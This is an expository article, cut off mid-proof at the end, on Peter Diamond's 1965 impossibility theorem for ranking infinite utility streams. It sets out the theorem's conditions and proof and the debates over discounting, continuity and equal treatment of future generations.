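# Diamond's 1965 impossibility theorem on evaluating infinite utility streams

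## The theorem and its proof

Diamond's impossibility theorem is a result in welfare economics about ranking futures that have no last generation. Economists write such a future as a utility stream, an endless list of numbers, one for the welfare of each successive generation. The American economist Peter Diamond published the theorem in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). It shows that no ranking that compares every pair of streams can meet three conditions that might reasonably be required of it. The conditions are that the ranking treats all generations equally, that it counts a gain to any generation as an improvement so long as no other generation loses, and that it is continuous. Continuity means roughly that a very small change in everyone's welfare cannot move a stream far up or down the ranking.

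When the number of generations is finite, adding up their welfare is a satisfactory way to evaluate a stream. Take three generations with welfare levels 3, 1 and 2. The total is 6, and it stays 6 if the first two generations swap levels. Raising any one level raises the total, and a small change in the levels makes only a small change in the total. With infinitely many generations, addition no longer works. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both sum to infinity, even though every generation is better off in the second.

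### Where the problem came from

The demand for equal treatment is much older than the theorem. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his ...", at least from a universal point of view, and that posterity's interests must concern a utilitarian as much as those of people now alive. *The Possibility of Ordering Infinite Utility Streams* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2004) quotes the passage from the 1907 edition of *The Methods of Ethics* as the principle behind the modern condition.

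In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, supposing that the community goes on for ever. He refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, writing that this practice is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", though he added in the same sentence that he would try out a discount rate later in the paper. Because an endless sum of enjoyment would not be finite, Ramsey assumed a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of it. The best plan is the one with the smallest sum. If the shortfalls run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they sum to 1. The method works for plans that reach Bliss or approach it fast enough, but it cannot rank a community that stays for ever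 at half of Bliss against one that stays for ever at three quarters, since both total shortfalls are infinite.

A general treatment came only with the axiomatic method, in which one states conditions on a ranking and finds which rankings, if any, satisfy them. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes, a few simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner.

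Diamond worked on this problem as Koopmans's research assistant in the summer after his last year at Yale, and became a co-author on the follow-up. As he told Moscarini and Wright (2007) in *An Interview with Peter Diamond*, he returned to it as a graduate student during a summer at the RAND Corporation, where part of his time was his own. He thought of another approach, which derived properties of the utility function from topology and a few assumptions, and had essentially finished the essay a week or two into the new semester. It was his job market paper and the opening essay of his MIT thesis under Robert Solow, *Essays on optimal economic growth* (1963).

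In his eight-page 1965 article, Diamond explored what several sets of axioms imply about impatience and gave sufficient conditions for a continuous utility function to exist. He did both for two notions of closeness between streams. One is the sup metric, which measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap in any single generation. The other is the product topology, in which two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long enough opening stretch, whatever happens afterwards. In the product topology, a stream with a thousand 0s followed by 1s forever is close to (0, 0, 0, ...), and one with a million 0s first is closer still. By the sup metric, both are at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...), the maximum for streams with levels between 0 and 1.

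Lauwers (2014) notes in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that Diamond himself attributes the theorem to the economist Menahem Yaari.

### The conditions

A stream is a list x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), where x₁ is the welfare of the first generation, x₂ that of the second, and so on. In Diamond's setting, every welfare level lies between 0 and 1. Lauwers notes that the model assumes each generation lives for exactly one period and population size stays constant, and that it represents each generation by its average welfare, ignoring how welfare is distributed within it. The model also assumes that welfare levels are comparable across generations. Otherwise, equal treatment would be meaningless, because nobody could tell whether two generations had exchanged levels.

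A complete ordering ranks every stream as better than, worse than or equally as good as any other. For example, it must rank (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) against (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, ...). The ranking must also be transitive, which means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Equal treatment, or finite anonymity, requires that exchanging the welfare levels of two generations leaves a stream equally good. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) are equally good because they differ only in which generation has a level of 1. Lauwers gives Diamond's axiom as an exchange between the first generation and any later one, while *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) gives it as an exchange between any two. The two versions are equivalent given transitivity. For example, generations 2 and 3 in (a,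 b, c, ...) can be exchanged by swapping 1 with 2 to get (b, a, c, ...), then 1 with 3 to get (c, a, b, ...), then 1 with 2 again to get (a, c, b, ...). Chains of such exchanges produce every reordering of any finite number of generations, so those reorderings also leave a stream equally good.

The principle that gains count is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and has several versions, some stronger than others. Each stream below improves on (0, 0, 0, ...) in a different pattern.

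- Strong Pareto: if some generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better. This makes (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), on the strength of a single gain.
- Weak Pareto: if every generation is better off, the stream is better. It is silent about (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but it makes (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...).
- Uniform Pareto: if every generation is better off by at least some fixed amount, the stream is better. The gains in (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) shrink towards nothing, so it does not apply there. It does apply to (1/10, 1/10, 1/10, ...).

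Diamond's theorem uses strong Pareto.

Continuity depends on how distance is measured, here by the sup metric. The distance between (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1/4, 1, 1, 1, ...) is 1/4. The distance between (0, 0, 0, ...) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, ...) is also 1/4, even though every generation's level differs. A ranking is continuous if, whenever streams that are no better than x converge to a stream y, y is also no better than x, and likewise for "no worse". For example, if (1/2, 1/2, ...), (1/4, 1/4, ...), (1/8, 1/8, ...) and so on are all no worse than x, then their limit, (0, 0, 0, ...), must also be no worse than x.

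A social welfare function is a rule that gives each stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers. A complete ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and continuity always has one, as Lauwers notes, crediting Diamond. The proof compares a stream x with the constant streams (c, c, c, ...) as c rises from 0 to 1. The constant stream is no better than x at c = 0 and no worse at c = 1. Completeness and continuity ensure that some constant stream in this range is exactly as good as x, and strong Pareto rules out a second one. Its level c can serve as the number for x. This is why *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* can state the theorem as the claim that no continuous social welfare function satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto.

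### The theorem

For streams with welfare levels between 0 and 1, no complete ordering satisfies equal treatment, strong Pareto and continuity in the sup metric.

The three conditions are jointly inconsistent, but any two of them are compatible. The discounted sum x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + ... satisfies strong Pareto and continuity, but it violates equal treatment because it gives (1, 0, 0, ...) a value of 1/2 and (0, 1, 0, ...) a value of 1/4, favouring the earlier generation. Ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their welfare levels satisfies equal treatment and continuity, but it violates strong Pareto because it treats (1, 0, 0, ...) as no improvement on (0, 0, 0, ...). The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some orderings satisfy equal treatment and strong Pareto but not continuity, as Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) recount in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility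 Streams*.

### The proof

The argument, in the form in which the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra reproduce it, runs on one specially built stream:

u = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...)

The stream u consists of consecutive blocks in which utility rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The step is 1 for generations 1 and 2, 1/2 for generations 3 to 5, 1/4 for generations 6 to 10, 1/8 for generations 11 to 19, and so on. Let v be u with the first generation's utility raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, v is better than u.

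We now rearrange u so that it looks almost like v. First, we exchange the 0 of generation 1 with the 1 of generation 10, which is the last level in the block of quarters. Generation 1 then has the same level as in v, but generation 10 has a 0 where v has a 1. To correct for this, we move that 0 to earlier generations, one place at a time, until it is just before the 1/4. The levels (1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 0) become (0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4).

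| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| u after the exchange of 1 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| u after the 0 moves forward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The rearranged stream is u after four swaps, each between two generations, so by equal treatment it is as good as u. It differs from v only in generations 7 to 10, by 1/4 in each, so its distance from v in the sup metric is 1/4.

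The same method works with the block of eighths. Starting again from u, we exchange the 0 of generation 1 with the 1 of generation 19, and then move the displaced 0 forward to generation 12. Eight exchanges give a stream that is as good as u and within 1/8 of v. The block of sixteenths gives one within 1/16, and so on.

So there is an infinite sequence of streams, each exactly as good as u, that converges to v. By continuity, v is no better than u. But v is better than u by strong Pareto, and this contradiction completes the proof.

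The first generation's gain gives v one more unit of welfare in total than u, and every rearranged version of u falls short of v by that same unit. The rearrangement only spreads the shortfall over more and more generations: four lose 1/4 each, or eight lose 1/8, or sixteen lose 1/16. The sup metric measures only the largest single gap, so the distance to v shrinks toward zero. If distance were the sum of the gaps, it would stay at 1, and the rearranged streams would never approach v. Someone who wants to resist the theorem could naturally question continuity here, since under the sup metric a loss of one trillionth to each of a trillion generations is no larger than a loss of one trillionth to a single generation.

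In another respect, the sup metric is the less suspicious of the two choices Diamond considered. It counts two streams as close only if they are close in every generation, so it does not itself favour the present. The product topology can count streams as close even if they differ greatly in the far future, and this makes the clash easy to prove. The streams (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, ...) and so on are equally good by equal treatment. In the product topology they approach (0, 0, 0, ...), so by continuity (0, 0, 0, ...) must be no worse than (1, 0, 0, ...), which contradicts strong Pareto. A critic could fairly object that this continuity condition has impatience built into it, but that objection does not apply to the proof with u and v.

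The proof also works under weaker assumptions than the theorem states. It uses only the half of continuity about streams that are "no better than u" (in economists' terms, that lower contour sets are closed). The other half would also be enough, since the argument can be reversed by replacing every level a with 1 − a and lowering the first generation's level instead of raising it. The proof does not use completeness, so giving up completeness alone does not remove the conflict. Even a ranking that leaves many pairs of streams unranked cannot satisfy all three of equal treatment, strong Pareto and continuity as defined above.

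### Finite and unrestricted anonymity

Each rearrangement in the proof moves only finitely many generations, and no such rearrangement turns u into v, so the proof needs continuity for its last step. Continuity becomes unnecessary under a stronger form of equal treatment, unrestricted anonymity, which requires that any rearrangement, even of infinitely many generations, leave a stream equally good. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) calls this condition strong anonymity and lists it and finite anonymity as the two main forms of anonymity in the literature.

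Unrestricted anonymity directly contradicts strong Pareto. In the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), let generation 2 take the level of generation 3, generation 3 that of generation 5, generation 5 that of generation 7, and so on along the odd numbers. Let generation 4 take the 0 of generation 2, generation 6 the 0 of generation 4, and so on along the even numbers. Generation 1 keeps its level. Each original level now belongs to exactly one generation, and the result is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Unrestricted anonymity implies that this stream is as good as the original, but strong Pareto implies that it is better, because generation 2 has gained and nobody has lost. Diamond's u and v give the same contradiction. Every level in u occurs infinitely often, and this remains true after a single 0 is changed to a 1, so some infinite rearrangement turns u into v.

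Even weak Pareto conflicts with indifference to all rearrangements of a stream. Lauwers presents an example from Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which the odd-numbered generations have utility levels 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and the even-numbered ones have 3/2, 7/4, 11/6, 15/8 and so on, rising towards 2. (Halving all the numbers brings them into the range from 0 to 1.) If generation 7 takes the level of generation 5, 5 that of 3, 3 that of 1, 1 that of 2, 2 that of 4, and so on in both directions, then every generation is better off, yet the new stream is only a rearrangement of the old one.

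These cases give more reason to reject unrestricted anonymity than to reject Pareto. In another of Lauwers's examples, 99 of every hundred generations in one stream have a level of 1 and the other has 0. In the second stream, one of every hundred has 1 and the other 99 have 0. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Unrestricted anonymity therefore requires them to be equally good, but finite anonymity does not.

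Lauwers proposed an intermediate condition called fixed step anonymity, which lets infinitely many generations trade places at once if the trades stay inside successive blocks of equal length. It makes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), since each generation only trades places with its neighbour. The condition is compatible with strong Pareto.

Later writers do not always distinguish the versions of Diamond's result. Bossert and colleagues do, crediting Diamond with showing both that full anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto and that finite anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto once continuity is added. Greinecker and Nielsen give only the finite version, with continuity in the topology of uniform convergence, which the sup metric generates. But *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) describes Diamond's result as an incompatibility among anonymity, strong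 Pareto and the transitivity of indifference, with no mention of continuity. That statement is true if it means full anonymity, in which case transitivity is not even needed, but false if it means only that two generations' levels can be exchanged, because Svensson's orderings satisfy all three conditions. Giving up continuity therefore allows finite anonymity to be combined with strong Pareto, but full anonymity still conflicts with it.

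## Giving up equal treatment: the case for discounting

Economists evaluating policies with distant effects have mostly kept continuity and strong Pareto and given up equal treatment. They multiply each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate with distance from the present, then add the results. Philosophers have mostly insisted on equal weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Ramsey's refusal to discount has provoked more debate than anything else in his theory of saving.

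Suppose each generation's weight is 0.9 times the previous generation's, so the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Economists call 0.9 the discount factor. These weights sum to 10, so every stream with levels between 0 and 1 gets a score between 0 and 10, and the rule can compare any two of these streams. It satisfies strong Pareto and continuity and violates only equal treatment, as does the discounted sum with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

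Diamond's stream u shows how the discounted sum avoids the contradiction. Rearranging u through the block of quarters raises generation 1 from 0 to 1 and lowers generations 7 to 10 by a quarter each. The gain counts in full, but the losses have weights of 0.53, 0.48, 0.43 and 0.39, so together they subtract 0.46. The rearranged stream therefore scores about 0.54 higher than u, whereas under equal treatment the two would be equally good. The rearrangement through eighths scores 0.78 higher than u, and the one through sixteenths 0.94 higher. These scores approach v's score, which is 1 higher than u's, so continuity and strong Pareto do not conflict.

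Discounting can also produce a best plan where adding up welfare without discounting does not. The Encyclopedia credits the economist David Gale with the example of a cake that never spoils and has to feed every generation. Suppose a slice of size c yields welfare of √c. Sharing the cake equally among the first n generations gives a total of √n, which grows without limit, so it is always better to include more generations. But sharing it equally among all of them gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan gives the first generation 19% of the cake and each later one 81% as much as its predecessor. A defender of equal treatment could reply that some problems have no best solution, and that discounting produces one here only because the planner cares less and less about later generations.

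### Koopmans's postulates and eventual impatience

Koopmans made a deeper case by deriving impatience from conditions that do not explicitly include it. In his 1960 paper, he assumed a utility function over infinite consumption programmes, which list consumption in each period, and set out five postulates.

- Continuity: a small change in a programme makes only a small change in its utility.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first period's consumption alone makes a difference to utility.
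- No complementarity between periods: the ranking of two first-period levels does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on what came first.
- Stationarity: if two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Best and worst: there is a best programme and a worst one.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes stationarity as the most debatable of these. In its example, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must, under stationarity, also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

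Koopmans reached the discounted sum itself only in 1972, as Lauwers recounts, with a slightly different list. He added that the ranking of what the first two periods receive must not depend on the rest, and he required that a programme with at least as much in every period be at least as good. Every ranking that meets the 1972 conditions has the form

(1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + ...],

where x₁, x₂ and so on are consumption levels, the function u turns consumption into welfare, and the discount factor α lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stationarity is what makes the rate constant. It requires the trade-off between periods 2 and 3 to be the same as between periods 1 and 2, so if period 2 counts for 0.9 of period 1, period 3 counts for 0.9 of period 2.

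Diamond did not assume stationarity. He showed that a continuous social welfare function that satisfies strong Pareto and a condition of independence between periods exhibits "eventual impatience". This means that, for every generation after some point, it is better to give a given benefit to the first generation than to that later one.

By strong Pareto, (1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...). By continuity, it is also better than (e, e, e, ...) if e is small enough. Under independence, the values of giving e to different generations add up. However many generations receive e, the total must be less than the value of raising generation 1 from 0 to 1. Since each of these infinitely many values is positive and their total is bounded, they must shrink towards zero. A gain of e to a distant enough generation is therefore worth less than the same gain to generation 1.

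The weights cannot stay equal forever, but they need not fall at a constant rate. A planner could use weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, or even give generation 5 the largest weight.

Independence is open to doubt. Lauwers notes that Koopmans himself did not consider it realistic and used it to simplify the investigation. In an example that Lauwers takes from the economist Geir Asheim, someone prefers (0, 0.75, 1, 1, ...) to (0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, ...). If all later generations have 0.25 instead of 1, independence requires the same preference, even though the second generation's 0.75 is now the highest level in its stream rather than the second-lowest. However, rejecting independence does not remove the obstacle to equal treatment, because Diamond's impossibility theorem does not assume independence.

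Koopmans did not take his result as a refutation of impartiality. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* describes him as "quite uncomfortable" with the result, and in 1965 he professed "an ethical preference for neutrality" between the welfare of different generations. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, he called it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" that discounting can deny countless distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption because providing it would require a substantial sacrifice now.

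### Arrow's two arguments

Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, applied these results to the ethics of discounting. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) distinguishes two arguments in lectures Arrow published in 1999.

Arrow's strong argument is that equal treatment is logically impossible for any ranking of endless futures that is continuous and counts every gain, because such a ranking must display impatience. He illustrated this with a world in which all goods perish and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up yields a small return to every later generation. With equal weights, the total gain is infinite however small the return, so it outweighs any finite loss, and the first generation would do better to invest more at any level short of its entire income. With a discount factor of 0.9,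 a perpetual return that begins in the second generation is worth nine times the amount each generation receives. If welfare is proportional to consumption, the investment is then worthwhile only when each unit returns more than 1/9 per generation.

The strong argument is valid, but it shows only that equal treatment is incompatible with the other conditions, not which condition to give up. Svensson's orderings treat generations equally and still count a gain to any single generation, though they give up continuity. The HET Website therefore overstates the choice when it concludes that if every generation counts equally, no single generation counts at all.

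Arrow's weak argument is moral. He thought that even if equal treatment were coherent, it would demand far more saving than anyone could reasonably ask of a generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this demand to two facts: capital is productive, so a unit saved now yields more than one unit later, and later generations cannot transfer anything back to earlier ones. A planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight may therefore ask the poorer early generations to enrich their successors.

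The consequences of equal treatment depend on the economy. Arrow wrote the discount rate on consumption as r = ρ + θg, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption per head grows by 2% a year and θ is 1.5, the rate is 3% even when ρ is zero. A dollar can therefore be worth less to rich descendants than to poor ancestors even when their welfare counts equally. In other economies, discounting welfare causes hardship for later generations. The Encyclopedia cites models in which production needs both capital and exhaustible resources. In these models, the best path with a positive ρ takes consumption to zero in the long run, while with ρ at zero, consumption rises indefinitely.

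Arrow supported the weak argument with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people may give some extra weight to their own interests. This could permit the present generation to save less than would be best for everyone. Unlike a constant discount rate, this extra weight does not make later welfare less valuable or give the present generation a reason to care more about its great-grandchildren than about later descendants.

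### How little the far future counts

Pure time preference gives later lives less weight even when they differ from earlier ones only in their date. At 2% a year, as Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for half as much as one that starts today. At 1% a year, welfare 500 years away has a weight of about 0.007, so one person's welfare today outweighs the same level of welfare for 144 people then.

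Koopmans's axioms do not determine the discount rate, and small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. Lauwers reproduces calculations of how much a dollar invested today must return in 200 years to be worthwhile. The answer is about $16 at a rate of 1.4% and about $206 at 2.7%.

Lowering the discount rate does not always protect future generations. Lauwers describes an economy that depends on a forest. If generations cut trees at a sustainable rate, each has a welfare of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can live at 0.1 while the forest expands, and the next n can live at 1 and use it up, leaving 0 for everyone after them. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights scaled to add up to 1, the sustainable path scores 0.25, while eight generations at 0.1, eight at 1 and the rest at 0 score 0.30. With a factor of 0.99, the planner still destroys the forest, but later.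 The best such plan then has 79 generations at 0.1 and 79 at 1. For any constant discount factor close to 1, some plan of this kind scores higher than the sustainable path.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls the underlying property a "dictatorship of the present". A ranking has this property if, whenever one stream is better than another, there is some date after which no change to either stream can reverse their order. With a discount factor of 0.9, (1, 0, 0, ...) scores 1 and (0, 1, 0, ...) scores 0.9. The generations from the 45th onwards have a combined weight of just under 0.1, so the first stream remains better even if all of them get 0 in the first stream and 1 in the second.

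Chichilnisky proposed adding a second term to the discounted sum that depends only on the long run, such as the lowest level to which welfare keeps returning. In the example above, this level is 0 in one stream and 1 in the other, so giving the long run enough weight reverses the verdict. The combined rule is still complete, continuous and strongly Paretian. It gives up stationarity, because delaying two streams by a generation shrinks the discounted difference between them but leaves the long-run difference unchanged. It removes the worst consequence of discounting, but still treats generations unequally by favouring generation 1 over generation 2.

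### Whether continuity already neglects the future

Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, make precise the objection that continuity in the product topology has impatience built into it. They study rankings that are "eventually blind", meaning that no change beyond some date can overturn a strict preference, even if the compensation offered grows with the delay. They consider all bounded streams, with no common ceiling on welfare levels. They prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology (a standard class) in which every continuous ranking is eventually blind. A ranking that is continuous in the product topology must therefore ignore sufficiently distant generations.

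If welfare levels have no common ceiling, a weighted sum that is continuous in the product topology is more extreme than ordinary discounting. When a planner adds up welfare levels with a discount factor of 0.9, a gain to generation 100 counts for about 1/34,000 of the same gain now, but a gain 34,000 times as large would make up for the delay. A continuous weighted sum can give positive weight to only finitely many generations, so after some point no gain, however large, can make up for the delay.

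The objection has much less force against the sup metric, which does not itself favour the present. But Andrade and colleagues caution that continuity in the sup metric is not the same as patience, because discounted sums are also continuous in that metric. The sup metric forces a preference for earlier generations only when combined with other conditions, such as strong Pareto and independence. Rejecting the sup metric therefore requires an argument against that metric in particular.

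### Discounting only for extinction

Chichilnisky and colleagues give two replies to Arrow's strong argument. First, Koopmans set out to define impatience for an individual consumer, and used an infinite future to avoid the complications of ageing and a limited lifespan. An impatient consumer discounts later parts of one life, whereas a planner who discounts future generations discounts other people. Second, they report that Diamond told Stern that economists should not use this line of work to decide whether to discount future generations' welfare. These replies are good reasons not to read the 1960s papers as moral recommendations, but they do not defeat the strong argument because, as Chichilnisky and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematics is the same whoever does the ranking.

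Their other answer is to rank uncertain futures by expected total welfare, without any pure time preference. They assign a utility of 0 to never existing and make two assumptions: everyone's utility lies between fixed bounds, and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If generation t has a probability πₜ of coming into existence and would contain Nₜ people, the expected population is

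π₁N₁ + π₂N₂ + π₃N₃ + ....

Each person's expected utility is their utility if they exist, multiplied by the probability that they do. If everyone's utility is between −B and B, the absolute value of the expected total is at most B times the expected population. The infinite sum therefore converges, and the planner can compare policies by their totals.

Later generations receive less weight only because they are less likely to exist. Suppose that all generations are the same size, the first certainly exists, and each has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The weights are then 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, the same as with a discount factor of 0.99, except that policy can change them. Halving the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% per generation doubles the expected number of generations from 100 to 200, and the planner counts the additional welfare as a benefit. Population growth also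 matters, because a generation twice as large has twice the total weight.

Sidgwick made an exception to his principle of equal concern for posterity, to account for the greater uncertainty of effects on future people, including whether they would exist at all. In 1967 the economist James Mirrlees explicitly allowed for a discount rate to reflect the likelihood of extinction.

The best-known application is the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. The Review discounted the welfare of future generations by 0.1% a year, treating the possibility that they may not exist as the only sound ethical reason to discount it. At that rate, welfare 500 years away has a weight of about 0.61, compared with 0.007 at a rate of 1%. Taken literally, 0.1% a year implies almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century, and only about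 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Those figures are open to dispute, but the risk of extinction is a factual question that evidence about asteroids, wars and diseases can help settle. Arrow thought the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on ρ.

The method escapes Diamond's theorem only if the expected population is finite, which is a very demanding assumption. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that people will exist in every future generation, the expected population is infinite, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. Two policies can then both have an infinite expected total, even if one is better for everybody. The expected population can be infinite even if extinction is certain eventually. For example, if the chance of surviving to generation t is 1/t, that chance falls to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without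 limit, so generations of constant size give an infinite expected population.

Chichilnisky and colleagues defend the assumption of eventual extinction by pointing to the future of the Sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes. These make an endless human future very unlikely, but the method requires its probability to be exactly zero. They also consider the possibility that extinction never happens, and give it a separate term weighted by its probability. This term depends only on the levels near which utility settles, or between which it keeps fluctuating, in the long run. It stays finite only because an endless future counts for no more than the highest utility one person can have. It also ignores any gain confined to finitely many people. A planner who wants to count such gains within an endless future has to rank infinite streams again, and faces the same conflict between equal treatment, strong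 Pareto and continuity.

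## Keeping equal treatment: giving up continuity or weakening Pareto

A planner who treats all generations equally and wants to compare every pair of streams must give up either continuity or strong Pareto. Continuity is the usual candidate, because it is easier to object to a ranking that ignores someone's gain than to one that can change abruptly when utilities change slightly.

### What kind of condition continuity is

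Economists disagree about whether continuity is only a technical convenience. Basu and Mitra, in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), treat it as one. Kuntal Banerjee and Mitra, in *On the Continuity of Ethical Social Welfare Orders on Infinite Utility Streams* (2008), defend it because estimates of future welfare are never exact, and a small error should not reverse the ranking of two streams. Svensson, in *Equity among Generations* (1980), considers it a value judgement, because someone has to decide which differences between streams are small. Nakamura, in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2026), finds continuity morally appealing and would rather weaken Pareto than give it up.

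An example with a poverty line, adapted from *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024), shows why Svensson has a point. A planner first counts the generations whose welfare is below 1/2, and prefers the stream with fewer of them. This planner ranks (0.49, 0.49, 1, 1, ...) below (0.5, 0, 1, 1, ...), because two generations are poor in the first stream and only one in the second. The ranking stays the same as both 0.49s rise towards 0.5, but reverses when they reach it. The same jump would occur with only two generations, so it isn't caused by the infinite horizon. Whether it is a defect is a moral question, because it depends on whether crossing a poverty line matters in itself.

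### Svensson's ordering

Svensson proved that some complete ordering satisfies both equal treatment and strong Pareto. He started from a partial ranking called the grading principle, which puts x at least as high as y if some rearrangement of finitely many generations in x leaves every generation at least as well off as in y. For example, (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0.1, 0.7, 0, 0, ...), since swapping the first two levels of the second stream gives (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0, ...), which is lower for both generations. The principle does not rank (1, 0, 0, ...) against (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, ...), because no rearrangement of either leaves every generation at least as well off as in the other.

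We can extend the partial ranking by choosing an unranked pair, declaring one of the two streams better, and adding every comparison that follows by transitivity. This cannot produce a contradiction. Declaring x better than y would create a cycle only if the partial ranking already put y at least as high as x, and then the pair would already be ranked. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that all pairs can be ranked this way. The completed ordering preserves every comparison made by the grading principle, so it satisfies equal treatment and strong Pareto.

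Szpilrajn's theorem relies on the axiom of choice because far too many pairs of streams remain to rank one after another. Under this axiom of set theory, infinitely many arbitrary choices can be made together even if no rule specifies them. Svensson's proof therefore shows that an ordering exists without identifying one. Some of the orderings it covers rank (1, 0, 0, ...) above (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, ...), and others rank it below.

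Svensson also showed that such an ordering can be continuous if the distance between streams is measured differently. His measure adds up the gaps between two streams across all generations and counts any total above 1 as 1. This blocks Diamond's proof, because the gaps between v and each rearranged version of u always total 1, so the rearranged streams never approach v.

Svensson's version of continuity is of little use to anyone who wants continuity as protection against error. Suppose a forecaster overestimates every generation's welfare by 0.001. The forecast is 0.001 away from the truth in the sup metric, but 1 away in Svensson's, the maximum distance, because a small error repeated forever has an infinite total. His continuity therefore protects only against errors that fade away in the distant future, but real forecasts are least reliable there.

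Banerjee and Mitra studied a class that includes most of the measures of closeness in use. They proved that an ordering with equal treatment and strong Pareto can be continuous under one of these measures only if the distances from (0, 0, 0, ...) to all streams whose welfare levels add up to 1 stay above some fixed positive number. If 10,000 generations have 1/10,000 each and the rest have 0, the distance is 1/10,000 by the sup metric and 1/100 by the square root of the sum of squared gaps. Both distances shrink to zero as the unit is shared equally among more generations, so both measures fail this condition. Svensson's measure gives a distance of 1 however the unit is divided. As Estevan and colleagues report, his is the coarsest measure in the class that works, so no measure in the class supports a stronger continuity condition.

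An ordering can be discontinuous even under a measure that passes the test. The poverty-line ranking is still discontinuous under Svensson's measure, because its two streams differ from their limits in only two generations.

Outside that class, continuity is easy to satisfy. Lauwers points out that if any two different streams are at distance 1, every ordering is continuous, because no stream can approach another without reaching it. This makes continuity "an empty concept". Estevan and colleagues build distances from the ordering itself. In their simplest version, the distance from x to y is 0 if y is at least as good as x, and 1 otherwise, so it can depend on the direction. They recommend directed distances because these can show whether a change is an improvement as well as how large it is. But a distance built to fit an ordering makes that ordering continuous however it ranks the streams,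 so its continuity is no reason to accept it.

### No numerical score

Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that even without continuity, no social welfare function satisfies both equal treatment and strong Pareto. This is true even if every generation's welfare is either 0 or 1. Diamond's theorem does not cover that case, because when there are only finitely many welfare levels, different streams are always at least some minimum distance apart in the sup metric, so every social welfare function is continuous.

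The proof begins with a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, one for each generation: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. For any number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives a generation 1 if its fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, y(p) scores higher than x(p), so there is an interval between the two scores.

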